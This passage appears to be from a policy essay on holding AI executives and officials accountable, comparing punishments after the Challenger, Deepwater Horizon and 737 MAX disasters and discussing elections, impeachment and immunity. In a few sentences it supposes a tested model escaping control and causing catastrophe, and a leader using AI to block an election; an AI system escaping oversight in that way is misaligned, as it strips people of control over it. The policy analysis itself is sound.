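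Other critics think that existing law is enough. Baker (2026), in *Like drunk drivers, AI CEOs should be criminally liable*, argues that AI companies are failing to control a product they know to be dangerous, and that the people who run them should face prosecution and jail. The comparison is apt, since driving drunk is a crime even when nobody gets hurt. But legislators had to create that offence, and some existing laws require the proof of intent that Ohm warned about. Existing law does back some government orders with the threat of prison. Wilfully breaking US export controls carries a sentence of up to 20 years for an individual, so Anthropic's executives would have risked prison if they had defied the Commerce Department in June.

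### Objections

Companies can protect their executives from most civil liability, but not from prison. They usually promise to cover directors' and officers' legal costs and damages, and they buy insurance to help do so. The legal scholars Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of US public companies had paid anything themselves. Legislators can restrict this protection. US clawback rules already forbid companies to reimburse executives for the bonuses they lose, and Britain's financial regulators do not allow firms to insure against regulatory fines.

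Personal liability may also fall on the wrong people. Bovens's problem of many hands makes it tempting to prosecute whoever wrote the most damaging email, often a fairly junior employee. After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, prosecutors tried a technical pilot but no senior executive. Laws that require proof of knowledge make this worse, since a chief executive can arrange not to receive bad news. The Senior Managers Regime and the *Park* rule are better here because they start from who had authority. However, they may punish a manager who did nothing blameworthy, which is tolerable for a modest fine but would be hard to defend for a 10-year sentence.

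A threat of prison could make companies less open, since an engineer may hesitate to write that a model looks dangerous if the message could later be used to convict her manager. Tsetis says personal exposure had the opposite effect at his company because it made him ensure that problems reached him early. He could be right about a company whose founder wanted to know, but one executive's account of his own conduct is weak evidence. The legal standard can influence which effect occurs. An executive has a reason to ask for written warnings and keep her replies if she can clear herself by showing that she took reasonable steps, but she is safer without those records if the prosecutor must prove that she knew.

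The threat of prison might lead the people best suited to run AI companies to refuse the job. A cautious candidate who took a 0.5% chance of prison seriously might ask for much higher pay or decline, while an overconfident one who thought catastrophe was impossible would accept. AI companies would then be run by the people the threat deters least. Tsetis doubts that personal liability discourages good business, since he built a company worth billions of dollars under it, and British banks have not run out of senior managers. The risk is real if the law punishes bad outcomes alone, but much smaller if careful executives know that taking the required precautions will protect them.

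Baker worries about who would bring the cases. He expects that after a major incident the current attorney general would threaten prosecution to extract a payoff for the president, then drop the case. An executive who expected this would learn to stay on good terms with the government, which might not improve safety. Baker adds that the federal Justice Department is not the only body that can enforce the law. But the FRONTIER Act would leave enforcement of emergency orders to federal officials and stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as catastrophic risk reporting and auditing.

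The hardest case for personal liability is an executive who thinks that a catastrophe would kill her too, because the threat of prison then gives her no additional reason for caution. If she releases the model anyway, she presumably thinks that the risk is small or worth taking, or that a rival will release something just as dangerous if she does not. The threat of punishment can still deter her from risking disasters that she expects to survive, such as a release that kills a few hundred people.

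A penalty for skipping a test or defying an order does not have this weakness, because an executive could be imprisoned before any catastrophe happened. It may deter even an executive who believes that a competitor will release a similar model within months. Holding back would hardly improve her own chance of survival, so fear of the catastrophe gives her little reason to wait. Fear of prison still does, because she would be punished only for what her own company did. Her competitor would have to face the same threat, and it will not if it is in a country without such a law.

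## Who was punished after Challenger, Deepwater Horizon and the Boeing 737 MAX

Nobody knows how often courts would convict an executive under a new AI law, but earlier disasters give some idea. The space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in 2010, and two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 364 people in total. In all three cases, someone inside the organisations involved had warned in writing.

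### Challenger, 1986

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the shuttle's two booster rockets, which Morton Thiokol built for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. On 27 January 1986, the forecast for the next morning's launch was in the twenties Fahrenheit, and Thiokol's engineers feared that cold rubber would not seal the joints in time. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, compared relying on cold O-rings to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. In a teleconference with NASA that evening, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F, the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight.

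The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission, reconstructed the rest of the evening from testimony. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation not to launch but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected to a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line, and the break lasted thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they realised that nobody was listening. Then Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four vice presidents reversed the recommendation, and one of them, Joseph Kilminster, signed it.

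Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to show that its motor was ready to fly, but that night the company had tried to prove that it would fail. Brian Russell, one of the engineers, still thinks nobody could have met that burden of proof, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026). Challenger broke up 73 seconds after liftoff, and its crew of seven died.

The warnings began well before that night. In July 1985, after engineers found a burned secondary O-ring, the backup seal, Mulloy imposed a "launch constraint", a formal hold on flights until somebody dealt with the problem. He then waived it for every flight, six in a row. According to the Rogers Commission, Boisjoly wrote to Lund on 31 July that a similar failure in another type of joint could bring "a catastrophe of the highest order". Thiokol had tested how quickly the rubber sprang back. At 100°F it kept contact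 with the metal, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not recovered after ten minutes.

The engineers also had better evidence than they used. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in NASA's official history of the Marshall center, *Power to Explore*, sorts the 24 earlier flights by temperature. Of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, three had damaged O-rings in the joints between the booster segments. All four flights below 63°F had such damage. Nobody at Thiokol or NASA had compared the two groups, and the teleconference centered on a dispute about two flights, one cold and one warm.

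Few of these warnings reached the people who gave the final approval. On 9 January, Kilminster signed a readiness certificate that did not mention O-rings, and the Commission found no mention of them in several inches of review paperwork. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, decided not to take the teleconference any higher. Rogers asked four senior officials, including the launch director, whether they had known of Thiokol's objections, and all four said no.

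#### The investigation

NASA investigated itself after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, but in 1986 the White House appointed outsiders to investigate the Challenger accident. Logsdon's *Return to Flight* recounts that the commissioners learned of the teleconference in a closed meeting and immediately barred anyone involved in the launch decision from NASA's side of the inquiry. They also expanded their investigation from the joint to include NASA's management.

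Rogers did not want prosecutions. "You don't want to punish," he told reporters, according to *Power to Explore*, and he thought full disclosure had advantages over indictments. A commentator in the Los Angeles Times (1986) argued that the evidence already pointed to recklessness and called for a criminal investigation, but prosecutors never charged anyone. William Lucas, Marshall's director and one of the people under examination, disliked even Rogers's approach. He said that a public inquiry made people more self-protective and less open, and that an internal one would have learned as much. The second claim seems doubtful, since an internal inquiry would have relied on some of the same managers who had kept the dispute from their superiors.

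#### What Thiokol paid

Thiokol's contract let NASA cut the company's fee by $10 million if a motor that failed to meet its specifications caused the loss of a shuttle or its crew. NASA also considered making Thiokol replace the hardware lost in the accident, which might have included the shuttle itself. But it feared a long court case in which Thiokol could argue that NASA had used its position as a customer to pressure the company into recommending launch. At the time of the recommendation, the two were negotiating another production contract, and a month earlier NASA had published rules that would let rivals bid for part of the business.

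NASA and Thiokol settled. Thiokol gave up $10 million "voluntarily", and in return NASA agreed not to conclude formally that the company was responsible, according to *Changes to the Solid Rocket Motor Contract* (1988), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. Thiokol also did about $505 million of redesign and recovery work without a fee, though NASA reimbursed its costs. The maximum fee under the contract still rose from $84.4 million to $86 million because the remaining work had grown. Boisjoly called this "zero accountability" and, in an essay on the Online Ethics Center's website, predicted that the company would recover its lost profit once production resumed. The GAO report gives his prediction some support, since Thiokol expected its maximum fee to reach $109.2 million after further changes, though it would have to do more work to earn it.

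Four of the seven Challenger families settled for at least $750,000 each, and Thiokol paid 60%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *4 Challenger Families Get Settlement*. Time reported that these families gave up any further claims against NASA and its contractors, and that the Justice Department did not regard Thiokol's share as an admission of guilt.

#### The managers and the engineers

Lucas and Mulloy retired within months, and other managers changed jobs. The most direct punishments went to Boisjoly and Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, both of whom had opposed the launch and testified to the Commission. Thiokol demoted McDonald and put Boisjoly on leave, according to McDonald's obituary in The Salt Lake Tribune (2021). Representative Edward Markey then introduced a resolution that threatened to bar Thiokol from future NASA contracts, and the company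 relented, according to KPBS (2021). McDonald became a vice president and led the redesign of the boosters.

Boisjoly sued Thiokol, alleging that the company had discredited him, threatened his job and removed him from the accident investigation. In *Boisjoly v. Morton Thiokol, Inc.* (1988), a federal judge in Utah held that such conduct, even if it had happened, was not "outrageous" enough to support a claim for emotional distress, and dismissed both of his lawsuits. Congress, by contrast, could protect the engineers through Thiokol's next contract.

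#### Seventeen years later

NASA redesigned the joint, set up a new safety office at headquarters and changed Thiokol's contract so that more of its fee depended on NASA's judgment of its work. NASA initially planned to resume flights by July 1987, but with outside panels watching the redesign, the shuttle did not fly again until September 1988.

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing another seven astronauts. Foam from the fuel tank had struck its wing during launch. Foam had also come off on earlier flights, and managers had begun to treat it as a maintenance matter. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this gradual redefinition of an anomaly as normal the normalization of deviance. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) applies the term to both the Challenger and Columbia accidents. During Columbia's flight, engineers again had to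 show there was a danger when they wanted photographs of the wing.

Vaughan largely wrote *History As Cause*, the chapter on the Challenger and Columbia accidents in the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report. In it, the board held individuals responsible for their actions but concluded that retirements, resignations and transfers alone could not solve NASA's problems. NASA's managers had faced almost no other sanctions after Challenger. The board also warned in *Report Volume I* that people inside NASA would resist the changes it recommended.

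### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

On 20 April 2010 the crew of the Deepwater Horizon were closing off BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico so that another rig could return to it later. They lowered the pressure in the well to test whether it was sealed. The readings showed that oil and gas were getting in, but BP's two supervisors on board, Robert Kaluza and Donald Vidrine, accepted a harmless explanation for them and let the crew replace heavy drilling fluid with seawater. The well blew out that night. Eleven men died, and oil flowed into the Gulf for 87 days.

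BP's earlier choices had added to the risk. Halliburton, which cemented the well, had recommended 21 centralizers, which center the steel pipe in the hole so that cement can fill the space around it evenly. BP used six. Four days before the explosion, a BP engineer wrote in an email, "Who cares, it's done, end of story." Halliburton's own laboratory tests had indicated that a similar cement mixture was unstable, and the company had sent BP the data in March without pointing out the problem.

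A presidential commission, the Coast Guard, the Interior Department and the Chemical Safety Board all investigated the Deepwater Horizon disaster. Senate opponents blocked a bill that would have let the commission compel testimony and documents, but criminal investigators and civil courts already had that power.

#### What the companies paid

BP Exploration and Production, the subsidiary that ran the well, pleaded guilty to 14 criminal counts on 29 January 2013, including 11 of felony manslaughter and one of obstructing Congress. A federal judge sentenced it to pay $4 billion, then the largest criminal resolution in US history. According to the Justice Department's *BP Exploration and Production Inc. Pleads Guilty*, the judge found that the agreement provided "just punishment and significant deterrence". BP also accepted five years' probation, a safety monitor, an ethics monitor and an outside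 auditor.

The obstruction count concerned the size of the spill. BP publicly estimated 5,000 barrels a day, and it admitted that a senior executive had manipulated figures to keep the official number low while its own engineers were calculating much higher ones. Government and independent scientists later concluded that the flow had exceeded 60,000 barrels a day.

BP's criminal penalty for the Deepwater Horizon spill was a small part of its total costs. In 2014 a federal judge found BP grossly negligent and assigned it 67% of the fault, with 30% for Transocean, which owned the rig, and 3% for Halliburton. BP then settled the federal and state claims for $20.8 billion. By early 2018 it put its total costs at about $65 billion, roughly a third of its stock market value before the explosion. Transocean pleaded guilty to a pollution offence and paid $1.4 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

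Halliburton pleaded guilty to destroying evidence. After the blowout, its staff ran computer simulations comparing six centralizers with 21 and found little difference, which weakened Halliburton's case against BP. A manager told them to delete the results, and investigators could not recover the originals. Halliburton paid a $200,000 fine, the legal maximum. It also donated $55 million to a wildlife foundation and later settled private claims for about $1.1 billion.

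#### What happened to the individuals

The Justice Department's *BP Exploration and Production Inc. Agrees to Plead Guilty to Felony Manslaughter* announced manslaughter charges against Kaluza and Vidrine in November 2012. Half of the 22 manslaughter counts relied on an old law against negligence by ships' officers and crew. The trial judge dismissed those counts, and an appeals court agreed in 2015 that the law did not cover men who supervised drilling. Prosecutors dropped the other manslaughter counts that December. Vidrine pleaded guilty to a pollution misdemeanour and received ten months' probation. A jury acquitted Kaluza of the same pollution charge in February 2016.

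BP admitted in court that the negligence of these two men killed 11 people, but no court convicted either of them of causing a death.

Prosecutors charged three others over what they did after the explosion:

- David Rainey, BP's vice president for exploration in the Gulf, faced charges of obstructing Congress and lying to investigators about the size of the spill. The judge threw out the obstruction charge, and a jury acquitted him of the other in 2015.
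- Kurt Mix, a BP engineer who had deleted text messages about the flow rate, won a new trial after a jury convicted him of obstruction. He then pleaded guilty to a computer misdemeanour and received six months' probation.
- Anthony Badalamenti, the Halliburton manager who ordered the deletions, pleaded guilty to destroying evidence and received a year's probation.

BP's chief executive, Tony Hayward, left that October with a year's salary of about £1 million and a pension of roughly £600,000 a year. Prosecutors did not charge him or any other member of BP's board.

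#### New rules and the question of improvement

The Interior Department broke up the agency that had collected oil revenue and regulated safety. It tightened the rules for wells in 2016, relaxed some of them in 2019 and restored part of what it had dropped in 2023. Congress left in place a 1990 law that capped an offshore operator's liability for economic damage at $75 million, though the cap has been adjusted for inflation. BP had chosen not to rely on the cap, and the court's finding of gross negligence would have removed it anyway.

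No blowout on that scale has happened in US waters since, but such blowouts were rare before 2010 as well. BP's earlier history is more troubling, because another of its subsidiaries was still on probation when the Deepwater Horizon exploded. That subsidiary had pleaded guilty over a 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery that killed 15 workers. It paid a $50 million fine and began three years' probation in March 2009.

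### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the plane handled, and added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the plane had two. Boeing persuaded the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US aircraft, to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of up to $1 million per plane if its pilots needed that training.

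On 29 October 2018, false sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the crash killed 189 people. After the crash, the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. Boeing began work on new software, and the FAA warned pilots but let the planes keep flying. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people. Countries around the world then grounded the MAX, the United States among the last, and US airlines did not carry passengers on it again until December 2020.

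Boeing had records of warnings about MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly in a simulator, a delay he considered catastrophic. In 2015, an engineer asked whether the design was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016, Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot, found MCAS behaving erratically in a simulator and wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". A committee of the House of Representatives published many of these documents in 2019 and 2020. Accident investigators in Indonesia and Ethiopia, the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also examined the crashes.

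#### A criminal case that ended without a conviction

In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving the FAA about MCAS. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, they would drop the charge after three years if the company improved its compliance. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.77 billion to its airline customers, $500 million to the victims' families and a criminal fine of $243.6 million, about 21 hours of its 2018 revenue. The agreement attributed the deception to two technical pilots and stated that senior management had not facilitated it.

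On 5 January 2024, two days before the three-year agreement was due to end, a panel covering an unused door blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX at about 16,000 feet, though nobody died. In May, prosecutors concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to build a proper compliance programme, and in July Boeing agreed to plead guilty and accept an outside monitor. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected that deal in December, objecting to how the government would choose the monitor and to the court's small role in supervising the company.

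In May 2025 prosecutors signed a non-prosecution agreement that required Boeing to pay or invest about $1.1 billion, including another $444.5 million for the victims' families, but did not require a guilty plea or an independent monitor. Judge O'Connor, who had once written that Boeing's offence might be "the deadliest corporate crime" in US history, dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. He disagreed that dismissal served the public interest but concluded that he had no power to refuse it. Families of the victims then asked a federal appeals court to revive the case, arguing that prosecutors had violated their rights as crime victims.

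Boeing's compensation to airlines and extra production costs during the grounding came to about $20 billion, far more than the fine. In 2021 the company accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash in a deal that let the families seek compensation but not punitive damages.

#### The pilot, the chief executive and the directors

Forkner was the only person prosecutors charged. His lawyers argued that he was a scapegoat and that engineers had not told him about a late change to MCAS. In March 2022 a Texas jury deliberated for less than two hours before acquitting him of all four remaining counts.

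Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive, lost his job in December 2019. He received no severance pay but kept about $62 million in pension and stock. In 2022 he paid a $1 million fine and Boeing paid $200 million to settle SEC claims that they had misled investors about the 737 MAX's safety. Both settled without admitting or denying the findings. Shareholders also sued the directors for failing to oversee safety. The directors settled for $237.5 million, and their insurers paid all of it.

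#### The 2020 law and the missing bolts

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems like MCAS, gives the FAA more control over the company employees who certify planes on its behalf, and strengthens protection for workers who report safety problems. It also set a two-year deadline after which new planes would need a modern cockpit alert system. When two MAX models were about to miss it, Congress exempted them in return for other safety changes.

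The panel blew off a 737 MAX in 2024 because four bolts were missing. Boeing workers had removed it to make a repair, and the company could not find any record of the removal. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing's poor training and supervision, and weak oversight by the FAA. Faulty assembly is a different problem from hiding software from a regulator, but it happened after Boeing had promised to change.

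### The three cases compared

| | Challenger | Deepwater Horizon | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 7 | 11 | 346 |
| Main cost to the company | $10 million fee cut for Thiokol | About $65 billion for BP | $2.5 billion in the 2021 agreement, about $20 billion from the grounding |
| Criminal case against companies | None | BP, Transocean and Halliburton pleaded guilty | Boeing charged in 2021, charge dismissed in 2025 |
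| People prosecuted | None | Five | One |
| Results of those cases | None | Three misdemeanour convictions, two acquittals | One acquittal |
| Prison sentences | None | None | None |
| Most senior figure to leave | Marshall's director retired | BP's chief executive, with a year's salary and pension | Boeing's chief executive, with about $62 million |
| Later failure | Columbia, 2003 | No comparable US blowout | Door panel, 2024 |

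People often complain that after such disasters the company pays while the people who made the decisions go unpunished. That describes BP well and Boeing fairly well. Thiokol's case was worse because the company paid little too. It forfeited a fee equal to the penalty in its contract, and in return it avoided a formal finding of responsibility.

Several senior people lost their jobs and reputations, but nobody went to prison. The largest payment by an individual was Muilenburg's $1 million, less than 2% of what he left Boeing with.

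All three convictions followed guilty pleas, and none was for a death. Vidrine's offence was pollution, while Mix and Badalamenti had deleted records. This fits the case for tying criminal penalties to specific duties, but these penalties were too light to deter anyone. Halliburton's fine for destroying evidence would have been worth paying if deleting the simulations had reduced its later settlement by even 1%.

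Investigators relied heavily on internal documents. Without Boisjoly's memo, BP's flow estimates and Forkner's messages, they would have had mostly the recollections of people with a reason to forget. Testimony mattered most for the Challenger teleconference, because the fax Kilminster signed left out the engineers' continued opposition. Executives had mostly not put their doubts in writing, but the engineers and pilots below them had, and Forkner's frank messages led to his trial.

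### Why three cases cannot measure deterrence

Each of the three companies had reason to fear a penalty at the time of a failure. Thiokol's contract put $10 million at stake, another BP subsidiary was on probation, and Boeing was in the last days of its deferred prosecution when the panel came off. The threats did not prevent those failures, but they may have prevented others. All three cases are included here only because something went wrong, and an investigator cannot count the launches, wells and aircraft designs that somebody stopped for fear of the consequences.

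McDonald came close to being such a case. On the night before the launch, he told the NASA managers at the Cape that if anything went wrong, he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had told them to fly outside the motor's tested limits. He later said he had refused to sign the launch recommendation. The prospect of an inquiry evidently influenced him, but Kilminster could sign in his place. If Kilminster had felt the same way, the launch would probably have been delayed by a day or more, and nobody would now cite that night as a success for accountability.

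Counting accidents before and after a penalty does not solve the problem either, because serious accidents are too rare. The shuttle flew 135 times and lost two crews, on the 25th and 113th flights. If the risk had been the same on every flight, there would have been about a one in three chance of at least one of the two losses falling in the first 25, so the longer gap after 1986 does not show that the shuttle became safer. Even if the risk did fall, the redesigned joint is a more obvious explanation than Thiokol's lost fee. The companies and their regulators changed equipment, managers and rules at about the same time as the penalties, so nobody can separate the effects of those changes from the effects of the penalties.

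A long run without accidents can also mislead the people in charge. On the day the Deepwater Horizon exploded, executives from BP and Transocean were on board to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made someone miss a day of work.

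## Elections and other sanctions on public officials

When a government decides whether to stop a model, it has no shareholders to bear a fine, and its officials have no bonuses to repay. Politicians who decide badly mainly risk losing office.

### How the threat of losing office works

*The Control of Politicians* (Barro, 1973) assumes that politicians serve their own interests. They can profit from office by overpaying government contractors, who give them campaign contributions or the promise of a job in return. Voters decide how much of this they will tolerate and vote out anyone who exceeds the limit.

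Suppose a governor could make $1 million in a four-year term by giving contractors everything they want, and her salary matches what she could earn elsewhere. She hopes to serve one more term and discounts future money at 5% a year, so the $1 million she could make in it is worth about $820,000 to her today. Voters can therefore limit her to about $180,000 in the current term. If they set the limit much lower, she would gain more by taking the full $1 million now and leaving office. Elections every two years would let voters limit her to about 10% of what she could take, instead of 18%, because she would face the penalty sooner.

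Voters rarely see what officials do. In Ferejohn's *Incumbent performance and electoral control* (1986), voters judge officials by results, which depend on effort and luck, and re-elect anyone whose results reach a certain standard. If the standard is too high, an official who has bad luck stops trying, and if it is too low, she makes less effort than she could. Gieczewski and Li (2023) corrected the solution to this model and found that voters get more effort early on if they start with a demanding standard and relax it over time.

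Ferejohn also required that voters would want to carry out their threat to vote an official out when the time came. In his model they would, because all politicians are alike and voters lose nothing by replacing one.

Real politicians differ, and in *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (1999), Fearon argued that voters mainly use elections to select good types of politician rather than to punish poor performance. On this view, a past failure counts against a president as evidence of how he will govern next. Voters who care about the future will keep a president who deserves to lose if the challenger looks even slightly worse, and the president can foresee this.

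If a president lets a developer publish a dangerous model's weights, voting him out afterwards protects nobody from the model. If no similar decision will ever come up again, voters who care only about the future would remove him only if the decision revealed a carelessness that might also show up in a war or a pandemic. The threat of defeat could still have influenced him beforehand, so Barro's account applies here too, provided that voters are willing to punish him for the past. Selection can help only at the election before the decision, when voters will have little to go on because few candidates have a record of such decisions.

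### Leaders who cannot run again

The threat of defeat has no effect on a politician in her final term. Barro suggested making her pension depend on how she behaved during that term, or letting her party reward her with a later appointment. Ferejohn pointed out that the problem can spread to earlier terms. If voters expect a politician to misbehave in her last term, they will not re-elect her, so the term before becomes her last and she misbehaves then instead.

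Some US governors can run for re-election and others cannot, so comparing them can test whether elections affect policy. Besley and Case (1995), in *Does Electoral Accountability Affect Economic Policy Choices?*, studied governors from 1950 to 1986. Taxes and spending were higher when a term limit prevented the governor from running again, but only under Democrats. When they added data up to the mid-1990s, the effect had faded.

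Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2011), in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*, suggested that changes in term limits had hidden the effect of weaker incentives on governors who could not run again. Many states had raised their limit from one term to two, so more of these governors had already won re-election once and were probably better on average.

To separate the two effects, the researchers studied 14 states that had made the change, comparing first-term governors who could run again with those who could not. Under governors who could run again, taxes and spending per person were about 4% to 5% lower and annual economic growth was nearly 0.7 percentage points higher. Having been reelected made a difference of similar size, which supports Fearon's account as well as Barro's. The researchers counted low spending as good performance because voters tend to punish governors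 for raising spending quickly, but a voter who wanted better schools might disagree.

The Constitution bars President Trump, now in his second term, from being elected to a third. Evidence from governors suggests that leaders who cannot be reelected keep most of their other reasons to behave well, such as party loyalty and concern for their reputation. But that evidence comes from decisions about ordinary budgets, and no comparable evidence exists for a decision that might cause a catastrophe.

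### Rewards for relief and none for prevention

Even a president who wants re-election may have little reason to prevent a disaster. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) matched county results in US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of storm, flood and earthquake damage and of federal spending. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences. They compared each county with itself over time, controlling for national swings, disaster damage and the county's previous vote.

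Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief. Raising relief from $1 to $10 a person gained the party about 0.77 percentage points in a county, or roughly one vote for every $27,000 spent. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, although the researchers estimated that each dollar prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year cycle and about $15 over its lifetime. Those are averages, and additional projects might save less. From 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

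Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations for why voters ignore preparedness spending. Voters ignored preparedness projects even when the same president started and finished them, so confusion about who deserved the credit does not seem to be the reason. They ignored large projects as much as small ones. They rewarded relief only when it went directly to individuals, but too little preparedness money did to tell whether voters would reward that too. Healy and Malhotra also suggested, without testing it, that voters cannot see the damage that preparedness prevented.

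That last explanation would apply strongly to AI. Suppose a president makes a developer spend six more months testing a model that has a 1% chance of escaping and causing a catastrophe, and the testing finds the flaw and removes the risk. Voters see a six-month delay and no catastrophe. If he had allowed the release, there would have been a 99% chance of no delay and no catastrophe, and voters who judge by results would then have preferred the reckless decision. If the catastrophe did happen, he could still win some votes by sending money to the survivors. How people divide blame between acting and delaying may tilt his choice further.

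Prevention can win votes when the danger is fresh in people's minds. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64% of California voters approved a $4.1 billion bond for flood defences. The measure won 67% in Los Angeles County, which would get little of the money. But in New Orleans, concern about flooding did not last. In late 2006, 30% of residents put repairing the levees and pumps among the top two priorities for rebuilding, and by mid-2008 only 2% of voters called hurricane protection the top concern. After a near miss such as the Hugging Face break-in, politicians may have a similarly short period in which voters would reward them for acting.

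### Elections and the timing of AI decisions

If a developer published dangerous model weights in January 2027, Americans could not vote on the presidency until November 2028. Misuse might become visible only after that, under a president who had nothing to do with the decision. A two-year pause that began in the same month would have about two months left on election day, so the vote could do little to shorten it. A leader with powerful enough AI might also be able to prevent the election or keep its result from taking effect.

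Voters also cannot judge decisions they do not know about. The public learned of the Commerce Department's order on Anthropic's models because the company announced it. If officials had looked at the same models and decided to do nothing, the public might not have found out.

Publishing every decision would not necessarily fix this. *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?* uses a series of models to show that giving voters more information can make government worse, because politicians change their behaviour in response. For example, a president who knows that voters will see his decision about an AI model may choose whatever looks decisive.

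The official who signs such an order may not face voters. A commerce secretary answers to the president, and voters can punish her only by voting against him or his party. They must use that same vote to judge him on the economy, wars and everything else. List and Sturm (2006) explain that many economists therefore doubt that elections influence secondary issues, since voters may reasonably not learn about policies that hardly affect them. But their study of environmental policy in US states found that elections did have an influence, because some people vote on that issue alone. So the threat of defeat could discipline officials on AI policy if enough people voted on it.

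### Data centers on the ballot

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 produced the clearest evidence so far that AI can be a voting issue. Local ballots included 41 measures on data centers, which house the computers that run AI models. Bonatesta (2026) reports in *Voters favored limiting data center development* that voters sided with restriction on 40 of them. They approved 27 measures against data centers, including five complete bans and twelve partial ones, and rejected 13 that favored them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments.

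Data centers were also an issue in Ohio's Senate race, which Sherrod Brown won after calling his Republican opponent "the face of data centers" (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

None of the measures concerned releasing models, testing them or keeping them under control. Trapnell lists voters' worries as water, electricity, land and noise, and Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, also points to anger over utility bills and pollution. People notice these effects themselves, much as they notice a relief payment, but they do not notice a model's 1% chance of escaping.

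Strong opinions also did not always decide people's votes. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most important one. Most Republicans opposed a new one in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

Unlike an election, a local measure can also let people vote before construction starts. Grove City, Ohio, now requires voter approval for developments above a certain size. There is no such vote before an AI developer publishes a model's weights.

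### Impeachment, dismissal and prosecution

Congress can remove a president or a cabinet secretary without waiting for an election. The House of Representatives impeaches by a simple majority, and the Senate convicts by a two-thirds vote. The Senate has convicted only federal judges. President Andrew Johnson escaped conviction by one vote in 1868. In 2021 the Senate tried Donald Trump after he had left office, and 57 senators voted to convict him, 10 short of the 67 needed. So the Senate can try a leader who will never face voters again. A president removed by the Senate also loses his pension of about $250,000 a year, a small version of what Barro had in mind.

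The U.S. Constitution allows impeachment for "Treason, Bribery, or other high Crimes and Misdemeanors". In 1787 its drafters considered adding "maladministration", but James Madison objected that the term was so vague that it would let the Senate remove a president whenever it liked. An honest misjudgment about an AI model would therefore be a weak ground for removal.

Dismissal is much faster. A president can fire a commerce secretary at any time and for any reason, including a decision the president approved. The secretary therefore has more reason to fear embarrassing the president than being wrong about an AI model, especially if the harm would appear after both had left office.

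In 2024, the Supreme Court made it harder to prosecute former presidents. It ruled six to three in *Trump v. United States* that a former president has absolute immunity for using powers that the Constitution gives to the president alone, such as granting pardons. For other official acts he has at least presumptive immunity, which prosecutors can overcome only by showing that the charge would pose no danger of intruding on the executive branch's authority. He has no immunity for unofficial acts. Courts may not examine his motives when deciding whether an act was official.

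A president's decision to suspend a model or leave it alone would almost certainly be an official act. The ruling changes little for a president who makes an honest mistake, because misjudging a model's risk is not a crime. It could protect one who chose not to suspend a dangerous model to help a company his family had invested in. Prosecutors could still charge him with taking a bribe, but they could not use his advisers' testimony to probe the official act. The ruling does not cover a commerce secretary, though the president can pardon her for federal crimes.

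Victims have little chance of collecting damages from the officials or from the government. In 1947 a ship loaded with fertiliser from a US government programme exploded at Texas City, killing more than 500 people. In *Dalehite v. United States* (1953), the Supreme Court ruled that the victims could not sue, because the law that lets people sue the federal government makes an exception for officials' policy judgments. Congress voted them some compensation in 1955. A decision to allow or stop a frontier model would probably fall under the same exception.

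Iceland's parliament charged Geir Haarde, who was prime minister when the country's banks collapsed in 2008, with negligence for failing to prevent the disaster. In 2012 a special court acquitted him on three counts and convicted him of failing to hold cabinet meetings about the crisis, but it imposed no punishment. Proving that a meeting never took place is far easier than proving that a different decision would have saved the banks.

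## Blame for harmful action and blame for harmful delay

Iceland's parliament put Haarde on trial for failing to act, which is unusual because officials mostly get into trouble for things they did. When a delay causes harm, people often do not notice that anybody made a decision. Medicines regulators are a good example of this imbalance, because both their actions and their delays can cause deaths.

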